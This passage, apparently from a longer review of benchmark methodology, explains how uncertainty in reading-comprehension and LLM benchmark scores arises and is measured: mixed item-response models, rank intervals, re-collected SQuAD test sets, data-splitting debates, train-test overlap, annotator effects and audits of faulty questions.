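This is the item response formula from the previous section with every question's discrimination set to 1. P is still the chance of a correct answer, θ is skill and b is difficulty. The model is "mixed" because it treats skills as fixed numbers to estimate and difficulties as random draws, usually from a bell curve. An estimate of how widely difficulties vary lets the model predict a system's accuracy on new questions from the same population.

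NIST's researchers tested the method on results from 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and two other benchmarks. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave scores similar to ordinary averages. Its confidence intervals were the narrowest, followed by those from averaging repeated answers to each question, and then by the simplest intervals.

The statistical model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered the same question more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, but their accuracy varied more between questions. Adding questions would therefore be more useful for making the table score precise,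 while repeated answers would be more useful for the logic score.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions, and found that the method works when the model is well specified. The intervals may be wrong if, for example, a benchmark has many trivial questions and a few nearly impossible ones, because a bell curve describes those difficulties badly.

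For reading comprehension, the model also needs a term for the text. Mandujano Reyes uses a linear version, in which a score is the sum of an overall average, an effect for the system, one for the text, one for the question and random noise. It assumes that the correlation between two questions on the same text is the same for every pair and every text. If so, the model and Miller's formula give the same clustered error for a score. If some passages have nearly identical questions and others don't, Miller's formula reflects the difference, while the model uses an average correlation.

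Mistakes in the statistical model can be hard to notice. Mandujano Reyes compared six small language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. A statistical model with an effect for subject but not for question gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two language models. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from an ordinary paired comparison. In an early version of the simulations, the software estimated the variation between clusters as zero, so the statistical model showed no sign of the clustering that Mandujano Reyes had built into the data.

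The model is also limited for comparing systems, because it has no term for a system that does unusually well on some texts and badly on others. Its text effect is the same for every system, so it cancels out in a comparison between two systems.

### Ranking systems across subjects

Differences of that kind can change which systems can be distinguished on a benchmark. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, studied them with rank intervals, which give the range of places a model could hold in a ranking. They compared every pair of models with a significance test and adjusted for the number of tests. In a ranking of 15 models, a model that is significantly worse than 2 others and significantly better than 9 has a rank interval from third to sixth.

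One study used results from 15 models on MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects. It took 100 questions per subject, each with 100 wordings of the prompt, which makes 570,000 results for each model. The analysis that treated every result as a separate unit could tell all the models apart, and each rank interval contained a single place.

They then averaged each model's results within a subject and treated the 57 subjects as the units. The models' overall scores stayed the same, but many of the rank intervals now overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. When they used the 100 prompt wordings as units instead, the models were separated about as clearly as with single results, even with only 57 of the wordings. The overlap therefore came from differences between subjects, not just from having fewer units.

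Analyzing single results is a weak baseline because it counts 100 wordings of the same question as independent evidence. An analysis that treated each question as one unit would probably have given a result between this one and the analysis by subject. Single results can support a ranking on this exam, but a claim that one model would beat another on new subjects has to allow for differences between subjects. Texts play the same role in a reading-comprehension benchmark as subjects do here, and SQuAD 1.1 has fewer test articles than MMLU has subjects.

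Neuhof and Benjamini's *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) predicts a model's rank on a subject that is not in the benchmark. The method calculates a rank interval for each known subject, then forms the prediction from a low value among the lower ends and a high value among the upper ends. Neuhof and Benjamini built these predictions from 47 MMLU subjects and tested them on the other 10. They set the method to be right at least 45% of the time, and it met that target for every model. Most models' ranks varied by subject. In high-school macroeconomics the models fell into distinct groups, but in abstract algebra the evidence did not distinguish any of the 15 models from the others.

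## Experiments that draw new splits or new test sets

The standard errors in the last two sections estimate how much a score would change if a benchmark had other questions or other texts. Researchers have also measured such changes directly. Some wrote new test sets by a benchmark's original procedure, and others split the existing questions differently or changed only the number of training questions.

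### Collecting SQuAD's test set again

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran the largest experiment of this kind on a reading-comprehension benchmark, described in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. The first author, John Miller, is not the Miller whose standard-error formulas appear above. The team repeated the collection of SQuAD 1.1 four times, each time with a different source of text.

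Researchers built new test sets for SQuAD for two reasons. Teams had competed on its hidden test set for almost four years, and each chose its next design partly from the published scores. The best systems might therefore have adapted to quirks of those 9,533 questions, a problem called adaptive overfitting. Every SQuAD passage also comes from Wikipedia, so a SQuAD score is weak evidence of how well a system handles other kinds of text.

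For the first new test set, Miller and colleagues drew 48 articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles that Rajpurkar and colleagues had used. They left out articles in SQuAD's training and development sets, and took the text as it stood around SQuAD's release in June 2016. The other three sets use New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. In all four, they matched paragraph lengths to SQuAD's. Crowdworkers had the same instructions, interface and time per paragraph as SQuAD's, and the same pay after adjusting for inflation. But each worker wrote questions on at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

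The team then ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions, using the code and parameters their makers had uploaded. For a human comparison, the graduate students and postdocs on the team practised on 500 training questions, then answered about 1,000 questions from each new test set and from SQuAD's development set.

The table shows how far the average score fell from its level on the original SQuAD questions.

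| Test set | Articles, posts or reviews | Questions | Systems' drop in F1 | Systems' drop in exact match | People's drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 48 | 7,938 | 1.5 points | 4.6 points | 2.7 points |
| New York Times | 797 | 10,065 | 3.8 points | 5.75 points | 0.1 points |
| Reddit | 1,969 | 9,803 | 14.0 points | 20.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Amazon | 1,909 | 9,885 | 17.4 points | 24.8 points | 3.0 points |

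### Three parts of a score gap

Miller and colleagues split the gap between an old and a new test score into three parts. They worked with error rates, but the split is the same for scores:

old score − new score = (old score − old population) + (old population − new population) + (new population − new score)

Here "old population" is the system's accuracy on all the questions that SQuAD's procedure could have produced, and "new population" is its accuracy on all those that the new test set's procedure could have produced.

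- The first part is the adaptivity gap. It is large if designers have fitted their systems to the old test questions.
- The second part is the distribution gap. It is large if the new kind of question or text is harder for the system.
- The third part is the generalization gap, the luck of the draw in the new test set.

The new Wikipedia set uses almost the same source and procedure as SQuAD, so the distribution gap is small and a large drop in scores would point to overfitting. Scores fell by 1.5 F1 points on average, and 95% of the systems scored within 2.7 points of their original result.

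The pattern across systems is stronger evidence than the average. Systems' scores on the old and new tests lie very close to a straight line with a slope of 0.92, so a gain of one point on the old test went with a gain of about 0.9 points on the new one. If reuse of the test set had inflated the scores, the later and better systems would have benefited more from it, and their scores on new questions would have levelled off while their scores on the old ones kept rising.

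A slope slightly below 1 means that the best systems lost a little more than the weakest. XLNet lost nearly 3 points, while AllenNLP's version of BiDAF, an early system, lost 0.7. Mild overfitting could produce this pattern, but human readers, who could not have overfit to the test set, also lost 2.7 points. The new questions, or the answers crowdworkers gave to them, probably make it a little harder to score well. When the researchers removed faulty questions and answers by hand, the systems' scores on the new Wikipedia set rose by 0.86 points on average.

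Scores on the public development set also closely matched those on the hidden test set, even though teams had used the development set constantly to choose between versions of their systems. The exceptions were three systems whose makers had trained them on the development questions.

Exact match fell by 4.6 points on the new Wikipedia set, three times as much as F1. The new crowdworkers probably drew the boundaries of their answers differently, which lowers exact match more than F1. A researcher who had looked only at exact match might have mistaken the drop for overfitting.

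### How precise the new scores are

The 95% confidence intervals for F1 on the new Wikipedia set average ±0.6 points. Miller and colleagues calculated them as if all 7,938 questions were independent, but the questions come from 48 articles, or about 165 per article. If the correlation between questions on the same article were only 0.01, the design effect would be 1 + 164 × 0.01 ≈ 2.6, and the interval would widen by a factor of √2.6, to about ±1.0 points.

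The original test set has the same weakness, with 207 questions per article. If the correlation there is also 0.01, the interval for the difference between an old and a new score is about ±1.4 points. Averaging over 100 systems does not narrow it, because all of them answered questions on the same articles. A different draw of articles could therefore produce roughly the observed 1.5-point drop without any overfitting. For the same reason, the experiment could not rule out an adaptivity gap of about a point.

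The Reddit and Amazon sets have only about five questions per text. Even a correlation of 0.1 would widen their intervals by less than a fifth, so drops of 14 and 17 points are far larger than chance would explain. The human scores are less certain than the systems' because they are based on only about 1,000 questions per set. The interval for a difference between two human scores is up to about ±2.1 points, so a loss of 3.0 points is only just distinguishable from no loss.

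### Text from other sources

The new Wikipedia set is also a better baseline for the other three than the original SQuAD test set, because all four were collected through the same new process. Compared with that baseline, the systems lost about 2 further points on the New York Times, 12.5 on Reddit and 16 on Amazon. People scored 92.4% on the new Wikipedia questions and 92.1% on the Amazon ones, so the change of source hardly affected them.

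The drop varied widely between systems, as the F1 scores below show. BERT and XLNet are language models from 2018 and 2019, and the bottom three systems are older designs.

| Reader | SQuAD 1.1 | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| XLNet | 95.1% | 92.3% | 81.7% |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9% | 92.2% | 85.7% |
| BERT-Large baseline | 92.7% | 90.8% | 80.8% |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9% | 83.8% | 69.2% |
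| Jenga | 82.8% | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2% | 76.5% | 56.2% |

Scores on SQuAD predicted scores on Amazon reviews well, with a slope of 1.36, so two systems 5 points apart on SQuAD would typically be nearly 7 points apart on Amazon. Weak systems therefore lost more than strong ones, and no fixed number of points can be subtracted from every SQuAD score to get the score on reviews. Systems mostly kept their order, although XLNet fell from first on SQuAD to fifth on Amazon. XLNet also did unusually badly on the New York Times, where it lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 of exact match.

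To look for an explanation in the questions, the researchers labelled each answer by type, such as a person, a number or a place, and calculated every system's F1 for each type on SQuAD's development set. They then averaged those scores, weighting each type by its share of a new test set. For example, a system that scores 100% on one type and 75% on another would average 87.5% if SQuAD had equal numbers of both, but 82.5% on a test set with 30% of the first type and 70% of the second.

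On Reddit, this method predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the actual loss was 14. A similar calculation based on the difference in grammatical structure between a question and the sentence that answers it predicted a loss of 1.9 points. Reddit and Amazon questions need world knowledge about twice as often as SQuAD questions, but adjusting for the type of reasoning predicted almost no loss. Passage length did not explain the drops either. Hand-checking the Amazon questions changed the systems' average score by less than 0.1 points.

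The training data is probably the cause. All the systems had trained on SQuAD, and many had learned to read little besides Wikipedia prose. Some systems from a 2019 competition had also trained on five other question-answering datasets. The best of these systems beat every SQuAD-only system on Reddit and Amazon, but many others gained little, and all scored well below humans.

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) followed up with more than 350 models, comparing each model's F1 on SQuAD with its average F1 on 15 other datasets, including the four new test sets. Among fully fine-tuned models, the SQuAD score largely determined the average on the other datasets, regardless of the model's design or size. Models that answered zero-shot, or from a few examples in the prompt, did better on the other datasets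 than their SQuAD scores implied. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher than the best few-shot model on SQuAD, but the two were about equal on the other 15 datasets.

A fine-tuned SQuAD score therefore partly reflects learning SQuAD's own style, and part of the lead disappears on other data. Miller and colleagues measured drops for systems from 2016 to 2020 that had trained on SQuAD, so their results are a poor guide to how much a current general model would lose. The follow-up is weaker because most of its 15 datasets differ from SQuAD in their question writers and answer rules as well as in their text. Some are also small. Its versions of RACE and DROP have 674 and 1,503 questions, compared with 4,934 and 9,622 in the original test sets.

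### The dispute over random splits

Writing new questions is expensive, so other researchers have re-split existing data. The debate began with part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, collected taggers that had been reported as the best on a fixed, standard split of *Wall Street Journal* articles. They got six of these working and reproduced the published ranking on that split. They then drew 20 random splits of the same data, with 80% of the sentences for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing.

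Four of the five pairs of taggers next to each other in the ranking showed a significant gap in at least 19 of the 20 random splits. In the fifth pair, the Stanford tagger had beaten the older LAPOS by 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split, but its lead was significant in only one random split, and it scored lower than LAPOS in two. On a re-annotated version of the articles, it scored lower in 14 of 20. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that a single standard split can make a chance difference look like progress, and recommended testing on many random splits.

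Part of the failure comes from their method. Because they tested 20 splits, they used a much stricter threshold for significance, and a lead of 0.13 points that passes the usual threshold may easily miss the stricter one. But the reversals don't depend on the threshold, and they suggest that the two taggers were about equally good.

Gorman and Bedrick noticed a different problem with random splits. Their scores were slightly higher than on the standard split, probably because they had shuffled single sentences, so parts of one article could land in both the training and test sets. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and only once in the test set. Shuffling spreads such words across the portions, so the tagger encounters fewer unfamiliar words in testing. Splitting SQuAD by question would have the same effect on a larger scale.

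Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argued that random splits make systems look better than they are. They tried seven language tasks, none of them reading comprehension, with four kinds of test data:

- random portions of the original data
- the longest sentences, after training on shorter ones
- "adversarial" portions, which they formed by picking a random item and taking its nearest neighbours as the test set, so that the test data differ as much as possible from the training data
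- new samples from similar sources, such as news from another agency or tweets from a later day

The table gives their results for six of the tasks. Each figure is the percentage of a simple baseline's errors that the system removed, so higher is better.

| Task | Random | Longest sentences | Adversarial | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 96.2% | 96.0% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
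| Word classification | 52.7% | 23.2% | 25.0% | 27.9% |
| Detecting two swapped words | 80.8% | 69.5% | 70.6% | 45.0% |
| Headline writing | 9.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% | 6.9% |
| Emoji prediction | 12.5% | 19.6% | −4.0% | 9.1% |
| Sorting news by topic | 68.1% | 72.0% | 63.4% | 61.8% |

In all six tasks, the random split gave a higher score than the new sample. The seventh task, judging the quality of machine translations, showed the same pattern with a different measure. On average, scores on adversarial splits were closest to those on the new samples, but on individual tasks these splits could be too hard, as in headline writing, or too easy, as in detecting swapped words.

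The choice of test data also changed which system was better. Removing one component from the tagger lowered its score on random splits from 96.2% to 95.2%, but raised it on the new sample from 92.7% to 93.0%. Søgaard and colleagues recommended collecting several independent test sets, or using deliberately biased splits where that is too expensive.

In *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, Liu and Dorr (2024) reported results in favour of random splits on a different task, morphological segmentation, which means cutting words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". They used data from 19 languages and four kinds of model. In each language they set aside some words as a "new" test sample, divided the rest into training and evaluation sets either randomly or adversarially, and checked how well the evaluation results predicted the results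 on the new sample.

With randomly chosen new words, random splits predicted scores almost exactly. The best kind of model averaged an F1 of 0.80 on both the evaluation set and the new words, compared with 0.76 on the evaluation set and 0.79 on the new words with adversarial splits. Random splits also preserved the ranking of the four models slightly more often, in 91.5% of cases compared with 90.3%. When the new words were deliberately unlike the rest, random splits preserved the ranking in 78.7% of cases and adversarial splits in 75.8%, but adversarial splits predicted the scores better, with an average error of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for random splits.

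These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different kinds of new data. Liu and Dorr took all their new samples from the original dataset, so the randomly chosen ones necessarily resembled a random split. Søgaard and colleagues took theirs from another source or a later date, which adds a distribution gap that a random split can't have. Both effects appear in the SQuAD experiment, where the old test set predicted scores on new Wikipedia questions to within a few points but overstated scores on product reviews by 17 points.

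A random split that keeps whole texts together is therefore a reasonable way to estimate performance on more texts of the same kind, but it gives very little information about other kinds. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and similarly concluded that the choice depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Liu and Dorr also declined to extend their conclusion to other tasks.

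### Splits that change the mix of questions

Two experiments have applied this approach to reading comprehension. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, split BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, by how unusual each question was. They trained the language model GPT-2 on part of the data, used it to calculate the probability of each remaining question given its passage, and repeated this until every question had a probability. The least probable questions became the development and test sets, and the rest became the training set.

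RoBERTa-large answered 84.4% of questions correctly on random splits and 79.3% on this split, so it made a third more errors. Two other models lost 3.3 and 4.7 points. When Godbole and Jia measured how unusual the questions were using GPT-2 without first training it on BoolQ, RoBERTa-large lost only 2.1 points. The size of the drop therefore depends on how the split's designers measure "unusual" as well as on the model.

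Across their three random splits, RoBERTa-large's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so two teams that trained the same model on different random splits would typically get scores about 0.8 points apart. Three splits are too few for a precise figure, but the variation is large enough to hide many published improvements.

In *Benchmark Transparency*, Kovatchev and Lease (2024) used the published answers of 125 SQuAD systems to score those systems on different subsets of the test questions. They sorted the questions from lowest to highest on each of six properties, cut each ordering into ten equal groups, and scored every system on each group. They also scored the systems on 200 random samples the same size as these groups.

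| What changed between test sets | Standard deviation of F1 |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | 12.5 points |
| Discrimination | 10.6 points |
| Ambiguity | 8.3 points |
| Disagreement between annotators | 6.6 points |
| How predictable the question's wording is | 2.9 points |
| Passage length | 1.8 points |
| Random sample | 1.2 points |

"Discrimination" means the same here as in item response theory, and "ambiguity" refers to questions on which a model's predictions kept changing during training. The figure for random samples is close to the 1.1 points that the standard-error formula gives for 1,000 questions at a score of 85%. Test sets of the same size can therefore differ by ten times as much as the formula predicts if their questions are of different kinds. But no real benchmark consists only of the hardest tenth of SQuAD's questions, so these differences are closer to an upper limit than to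 the typical difference between two datasets.

Passage length had little effect, partly because SQuAD's passages are all single paragraphs, so the comparison does not test the effect of length in benchmarks that use whole articles or books.

*Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) introduces a Python library that makes such splits much easier to produce, with 31 ways of dividing a dataset. Some methods make the test set as unlike the training set as possible, some make the two as similar as possible, and others match their overall make-up. One keeps related items together in the same portion, which would suit a reading-comprehension dataset with many questions per article.

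Larson and Shah tested the library on tasks such as classifying texts and finding names in them, but not on reading comprehension. The harshest splits lowered text-classification accuracy by up to 36.1 points compared with a random split. But an unusual test set is not always harder. On a set of film reviews, one method produced training and test portions that software could tell apart almost perfectly, yet accuracy did not fall, because the method had mainly separated short sentences from long ones and the classifier handled both equally well. The method that produced the hardest split also varied between datasets, so Larson and Shah recommend trying more than one.

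### A separate set for tuning

A fixed split can also become less reliable with repeated use. Researchers usually check a neural network on the development set after each pass through the training data and keep the best version. Van der Goot (2021) points out in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* that this makes the development score of every finished system too high, through the selection effect described earlier for small development sets. Researchers who notice this may compare their designs on the test set instead, and so start fitting their choices to it.

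Van der Goot randomly chose 100 papers from a major language-processing conference in 2010 and another 100 from 2020, and counted the new models that each paper had run on test data. Half of the 2010 papers had tested fewer than four new models, but only a quarter of the 2020 papers had. If a test set stays informative for 1,000 evaluations, it will last for 250 papers that test four models each, or 100 papers that test ten.

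The proposed remedy is a fourth portion, the tune set, for choosing the best pass through the training data. The development set is then kept for comparing designs. For its final run, a team can add the tune set back to the training data so that no questions are wasted. In a trial of two parsers (programs that analyse the grammar of sentences) on nine datasets, final test scores did not differ significantly from those of the usual method. The benefit is a more trustworthy development score, which matters most when a team analyses its errors on the development set.

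The SQuAD experiment suggests that a test set can remain reliable after heavy use, but SQuAD's test set was hidden, and researchers received only a total score for each submission. With a public test set, they can run as many models as they like and examine every error, so it may become unreliable sooner.

### More training questions for the same test

The studies above varied the test questions. A few others have kept the test questions fixed and varied the number of training questions, which isolates the effect of the share of a benchmark's questions used for training.

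The most extreme example is the 2016 comparison of BookTest with the Children's Book Test described earlier. Bajgar and colleagues found that a single Attention Sum Reader model improved with the larger training set, from 68.6% to 76.2% on missing names and from 63.4% to 80.8% on missing common nouns. BookTest has more than 60 times as many training questions, or about six doublings, so the gain per doubling was 1.3 points or less for names and 2.9 or less for nouns.

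When the model was trained on a sample of only 230,000 BookTest questions, the same number as in the Children's Book Test's name and noun training data, its accuracy was around 10% lower than with the Children's Book Test data, although the same procedure had produced both sets from the same online library. The source of the training questions therefore matters as well as their number, and 60 times as much data from exactly the same source as the Children's Book Test would probably have helped even more than BookTest did.

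By 2020, models needed far fewer training questions. The paper on *FQuAD* (2020), a French reading-comprehension dataset, includes a learning curve, which plots the score on a fixed test set against the number of training questions. The model, CamemBERT, had already learned from a large amount of ordinary French text, whereas the Attention Sum Reader learned even the meanings of words from its training questions. CamemBERT's score rose quickly up to about 10,000 training questions and then flattened, reaching at most 88.4% F1 and 78.4% exact match. The model needed 30,000 or more questions to exceed the human exact-match score of 75.9%, and it never reached the human F1 of 91.2%.

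For scores from the 2010s, a difference between two benchmarks may partly reflect how many training questions each provided. MCTest's smaller set has 280 training questions and CNN has 380,298. A neural network trained only on the MCTest set would probably do badly even if the stories were easier to read than news articles. A fairer comparison would train the same model on equal numbers of questions from each benchmark, at several sizes, and compare the scores across all of them.

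For pre-trained models, differences in size between large training sets matter much less. SQuAD 1.1, RACE, DROP and NewsQA all have more than 75,000 training questions. If English models behave like the French one, all four are on the flat part of the curve, and putting 80% or 90% of the questions in the training set should hardly change the score. Their makers could also have moved some training questions to the test set with little effect on scores. Moving 10,000 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions, with their articles, would have doubled the test set and narrowed the interval for a score of 80% from ±0.8 to about ±0.6 points. Allowing for shared articles, the interval would have narrowed by the same proportion.

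These learning curves date from a period when scores normally came from models fine-tuned on a benchmark's own training set. The share of questions used for training makes little or no difference to zero-shot and few-shot scores. More fine-tuning can also make a score less representative of performance on other datasets. GPT-style models that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned on only 16 SQuAD examples did better on other datasets than their SQuAD scores implied, but this advantage shrank as the number of examples rose to 1,024. A comparison between a fine-tuned system from 2019 and a general model that answers zero-shot therefore reflects differences in both reading ability and practice on the benchmark.

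## Audits of overlap and faulty questions

Researchers have also learned a good deal about scores by inspecting the questions that benchmarks already contain.

### Test questions that repeat training questions

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined the open-domain versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, along with WebQuestions, a set of 5,810 questions taken from a search engine. The makers of all three datasets had split them at random by question. No question is repeated word for word, but many are repeated with slightly different wording.

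Lewis and colleagues used a program to compare test answers with training answers, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. A test answer counted as repeated if any accepted form of it was also an accepted form of a training answer. To compare the questions, they drew 1,000 test questions from each dataset and showed annotators up to 50 training questions with similar answers for each one. A test question counted as repeated if one of these was a paraphrase of it with the same answer. Two annotators independently labelled 100 questions and agreed on 93% of them.

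| Dataset | Test answers that recur in training | Test questions that recur in training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| Natural Questions | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| WebQuestions | 57.9% | 27.5% |

A repeated answer is weak evidence of a problem, since "India" or "2011" will turn up in any large set of factual questions. TriviaQA also accepts 13.7 forms of each answer on average, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions, so its answers are more likely to match. Repeated questions are more serious. In a check of 100 pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. For example, a test question and a training question both asked who played Pink in *The Wall*, but only one named the band Pink Floyd.

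Lewis and colleagues then scored published systems separately on each kind of question. The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions. Fusion-in-Decoder and DPR search Wikipedia for passages and answer from them, while T5-11B and BART are language models that answer without searching any text. The "nearest question" program finds the most similar training question and copies its answer. The last column estimates each score with the repeated questions removed, calculated from the other columns and the overlap shares.

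| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only answer repeated | Neither repeated | Without repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% | about 41% |
| DPR | 41.3% | 69.4% | 34.6% | 19.3% | about 26% |
| T5-11B | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% | about 15% |
| BART | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% | about 5% |
| Nearest question | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% | about 3% |

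The program that copies answers scored slightly higher than BART, though it can't answer anything new. Removing repeated questions doesn't change the ranking of the other systems, but it does change the gaps between them. Fusion-in-Decoder leads T5-11B by 15 points on the full test and by about 26 points without the repeats. Across the three datasets, systems scored between 37 and 82 points lower on questions with no overlap than on repeated ones.

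Memorization doesn't explain all of that drop. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and famous people, are rarer among questions with no overlap, so those questions are probably harder for any system.

### How the splitting rule lets repeats in

A random division by question makes this overlap almost unavoidable. Suppose a question has k paraphrases elsewhere in the dataset and the training set receives a share t of all questions. The chance that at least one paraphrase lands in training is

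1 − (1 − t)^k

The open-domain version of Natural Questions puts 86% of its questions in training. If a test question has one paraphrase in the dataset, there is an 86% chance that the paraphrase is in training, and with two paraphrases there is a 98% chance that at least one is. With half of the questions in training, these chances would be 50% and 75%. A larger training share therefore means that more test questions repeat training questions, as well as giving the system more to learn from. The overlapping test questions in Natural Questions had an average of 2.8 training duplicates.

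Splitting a dataset by document removes the most direct repeats but not repeated facts. An article about a king and another about a battle may both name the battle's winner, and crowdworkers may ask about the winner for each article. The version of Natural Questions that comes with Wikipedia pages also has this weakness, since many page titles reportedly occur in both its training and test portions.

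Overlap matters less when a system receives the passage, because it can find the answer there without remembering it. The scores above are for open-domain systems, so they would be a poor estimate of how much repeated questions raise a score on SQuAD.

### New combinations and new names

A test question can be new in different ways. Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, broke each question in the same three datasets into its question word, verb, named things and remaining details. They then sorted test questions into groups, which four annotators checked by hand:

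- overlap, where a training question is a paraphrase
- new combination, where every part occurs somewhere in training but never together
- new name, where the question mentions something that no training question mentions

On Natural Questions, a newer version of Fusion-in-Decoder scored 78.9% on overlap questions, 47.7% on questions with new names and 40.0% on questions with new combinations. The systems that answer from memory did much worse on the last two groups. T5-11B scored 81.5%, 12.6% and 17.5% on the same three groups, and BART scored 76.3%, 3.4% and 5.9%.

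Fusion-in-Decoder, a system that searches Wikipedia, has more trouble with familiar names in new combinations than with names that are new to it. Liu and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar names were an obstacle by replacing them with familiar ones in 100 questions and their passages. The system gave the same answer 73% of the time, and some of the changed answers came from faults in the swapping. It was apparently using the passages to work out what an unknown name referred to.

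Among the new combinations, accuracy fell as the best-known name in a question became more common in the training data. Many of these questions were about countries. When asked how many farmers there are in the United States, the system gave the number of farms, which was in a similar passage. Some questions were also faulty. "What is the average salary for a US congressman" has different answers in 2008 and 2012, but the reference answer includes only one. Half of the development questions that mention "US" are ambiguous in this or a similar way, according to annotations that Liu and colleagues used.

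### Questions by the same writers

Even if no question or text repeats, a system can learn the habits of the people who wrote the questions. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied this in three datasets where they knew who had written each item. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests of science and everyday knowledge, and in MNLI a system judges whether one sentence follows from another, so none of the three is a passage-reading benchmark.

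A few people wrote most of the questions in OpenBookQA. One of its 84 writers produced 24% of them, and a BERT model trained to recognise the five most productive writers identified that person's questions with an F1 of 0.8. Adding the writer's identity to each question raised the model's accuracy on the benchmark from 52.2% to 56.4%.

Geva and colleagues then made new splits in which the test questions came from five writers absent from the training set. On OpenBookQA, accuracy in all five splits was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size. Each split had only about 45 to 130 test questions, so the individual figures are imprecise, but their agreement is convincing. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell by 6 and 10 points in two splits and rose in three. On MNLI, which has 380 writers and 400,000 examples, the largest fall was 4.6 points.

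To test whether some writers simply ask harder questions, Geva and colleagues took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's questions from the test set to the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would not happen if the questions were just difficult, but it hardly changed in MNLI.

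SQuAD is split by article, so the same crowdworker may have written questions in both the training and test sets. However, systems lost only 1.5 F1 points on new Wikipedia questions that Miller and colleagues collected from crowdworkers years later, so question writers' habits probably account for little of a SQuAD score. These habits are likely to matter more in small datasets with few writers.

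### Questions without a correct answer

Even a careful reader cannot answer some test questions. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) manually sorted 100 random questions from the CNN development set.

| Type of question | Questions | Answered correctly by their neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Question's wording appears in the article | 13 | 13 |
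| One sentence paraphrases the question | 41 | 39 |
| Partial clues, such as a shared word | 19 | 17 |
| Needs several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Software mixed up the names | 8 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or too hard for people | 17 | 1 |

The last two groups make up 25 questions, so a system that reads perfectly would score about 75%, plus a few points from lucky guesses. Most of the faults come from generating the questions automatically. In one case, the software gave the same organisation two different codes, so the question seemed to be about an organisation that the article never mentioned.

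Chen and colleagues reported a test score of 73.6% for this network and 77.6% for five such networks combined, and concluded that little room for improvement remained. Their estimate of the ceiling is rough, because finding 25 faulty questions in a sample of 100 gives a 95% Wilson interval of 17.5% to 34.3% for the share of faulty questions. The CNN test set has 3,198 questions, so the 95% interval for a score is only about ±1.4 points, but that interval doesn't account for the possibility that a quarter of the questions may be unanswerable.

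Crowdworkers' questions have faults too. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples of 15 benchmarks to make what they call platinum versions, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave each question to several language models and read every one that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or badly constructed. The table shows the results for the three reading-comprehension benchmarks.

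| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Removed as faulty | Wrong label corrected | Questions left | Share of model errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 250 | 66 (26%) | 6 (2.4%) | 184 | 91% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 250 | 86 (34%) | 4 (1.6%) | 164 | 82% |
| DROP | 250 | 41 (16%) | 6 (2.4%) | 209 | 77% |

Crowdworkers had written many of the removed SQuAD 2.0 questions to be unanswerable. One worker had apparently changed "is" to "isn't" in an older question, producing "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

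The number of faulty questions an audit finds depends on what it counts as a fault. Vendrow and colleagues removed questions so open-ended that nobody could list all the good answers, though a human marker might have scored some of those fairly. They did not count it as a fault when the reference was "1" and a model answered "one". Their method can also undercount faults, because it misses any faulty question on which all the models agreed with the label.

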